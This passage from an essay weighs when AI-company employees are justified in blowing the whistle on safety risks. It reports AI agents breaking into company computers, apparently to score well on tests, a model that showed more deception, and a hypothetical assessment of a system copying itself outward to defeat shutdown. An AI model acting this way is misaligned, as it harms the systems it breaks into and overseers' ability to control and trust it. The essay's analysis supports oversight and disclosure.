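The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) quotes Coxon's warning that something like the July break-in will probably happen again, "Except the AIs will be much more capable." Robinson also thinks OpenAI's failures are growing as its models improve. On this view, the break-in was a small version of the catastrophe that insiders fear.

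There are good reasons to doubt that. An AI that broke into a company's computers would have to do much more to kill millions of people, such as producing a weapon or disabling essential services for a long time. It might also have no reason to go further if it broke in to do well on a test. As Mills explains, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models become better at cheating to get a higher score. Small failures also give people a chance to fix problems. After July, OpenAI tightened its network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and temporarily paused some training.

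A small failure is good evidence that a large one could happen when the same mechanism could cause both. Hot gas had eroded the seals on several space shuttle flights before *Challenger*, and Feynman called this a clue that something was wrong. The seals only had to fail a little more badly for the shuttle to be lost. Nobody has shown that a break-in by AI agents is similarly close to a catastrophe.

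But the incident is still some evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a company's controls will fail disastrously with future systems. She thinks an incident like the one in July is 90% likely if the controls are that bad, and 30% likely if they aren't. Learning of the incident should raise her estimate from 1% to about 3%. If she instead thinks any company testing thousands of agents would have such an incident sooner or later, her estimate should barely change.

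The sceptic's argument about fixing failures is weakest when a company hides them. Other developers can't learn from an incident they haven't heard about, and regulators can't check whether the company has dealt with the cause. An employee who reports a concealed incident can therefore cite both the escape and the company's response as evidence, and the response may be more worrying.

She can justify a limited disclosure without winning this argument. She can tell Hugging Face about the break-in to its systems without taking a position on whether AI will kill everyone. She needs to link the break-in to catastrophe only if she wants to disclose more than the break-in alone would justify.

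### A training run with a 1% risk

An internal assessment that gives a training run a 1% chance of loss of control clearly fails the strict reading. On the expected-harm reading, the employee first has to consider how much harm would follow, since the company might regain control or the system might do little damage. Suppose one loss of control in ten would kill everyone. The run then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, or 8.2 million expected deaths. If disclosure has a 10% chance of making the company cancel the run or remove the danger, it would prevent 820,000 expected deaths.

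The 1% will probably be somebody's judgment rather than a measurement, so the employee may prefer to make a precautionary argument. The reasons in the assessment would then matter more than the number, because they would give a regulator something to examine, which a number alone would not. For example, the assessment might explain how the system could copy itself to outside computers and defeat attempts to shut it down.

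The run is only planned, so the company hasn't exposed anyone to the risk yet. Writing the assessment was also right, and managers might stop asking for such estimates if employees leaked every alarming one. The employee should find out whether the executives have seen the figure and decided to go ahead without reducing the risk. If they have, she can report a decision to put everyone alive at risk. If they are still discussing it, they may be using the assessment as intended.

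A whistleblower can't always wait until the company plans to release the model, because a system that escapes control during training may cause harm before its release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The last good opportunity to prevent the harm may therefore be just before the training run starts.

OpenAI has made a public statement that would be useful here. At the New York hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked four companies to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, said she didn't know, but that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable." She also said companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people will stay in control of them.

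If an OpenAI employee found that the company had approved a run with a 1% chance of catastrophe, she could point out that its own representative had called that level unacceptable. Losing control might not lead to catastrophe, but a 1% chance of *loss of control* would still be hard to reconcile with an extremely strong case for control. Dwyer's answer isn't a formal policy, and OpenAI might say that she was speaking generally, but it makes it harder for the company to dismiss 1% as too small to matter.

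A US court might still find the harm too improbable. In California, the employee would be safer if the run also violated the company's published safety framework, because she could report the violation instead.

Even then, officials might be unable to stop the run. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill, circulated privately by Anthropic, under which the government could halt training only by proving an imminent risk to a court and explaining specifically how and when the model could cause a catastrophe. He thinks it's unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the next year would count as "present or impending", the draft's wording. If so, a 1% chance would be unlikely to count. The draft's test applies to government orders rather than whistleblowing, but an employee has less to gain from reporting a risk to officials who have no power to act on it.

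### What specific information adds

Specific information can narrow a wide range of probabilities. An employee who hasn't yet seen the weapons test might put the chance of a catastrophe from the model anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. If the test shows that the model solves a problem that has stopped past attackers, the lowest estimates become hard to defend. The highest estimates become hard to defend if the model only repeats what is in textbooks. An employee who wants to go public should be as willing to accept the second result as the first, and she should disclose any details that make the danger look smaller.

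It also suggests a remedy. Coxon wants development of the most advanced AI to slow down, which one company can't achieve alone. Two people told the *New York Times* that companies fear even an agreement among themselves to pause might break antitrust law. A call for a slowdown therefore has to persuade governments and the public, and Coxon could make one without revealing any secrets. The two OpenAI employees who complained about security described a problem their own executives could fix, for instance by delaying the tests until the systems were secure. If the executives refused, a regulator would know what to ask them to change.

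An employee can also compare a specific fact with the limits her company has set for itself. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly on safety tests and showed more deception. If the company later released a model with equally bad results and kept them quiet, an employee could ask why it hadn't cancelled that release too. She wouldn't need her own estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because she would be relying on a judgment the company had already made.

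This works best when companies publish their limits. The draft bill that Wiblin describes would stop US states from requiring AI companies to publish their safety plans and tests or to report incidents. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state law. If Congress passed the original version without federal requirements to replace the states', employees could have fewer published promises to compare with what they see at work.
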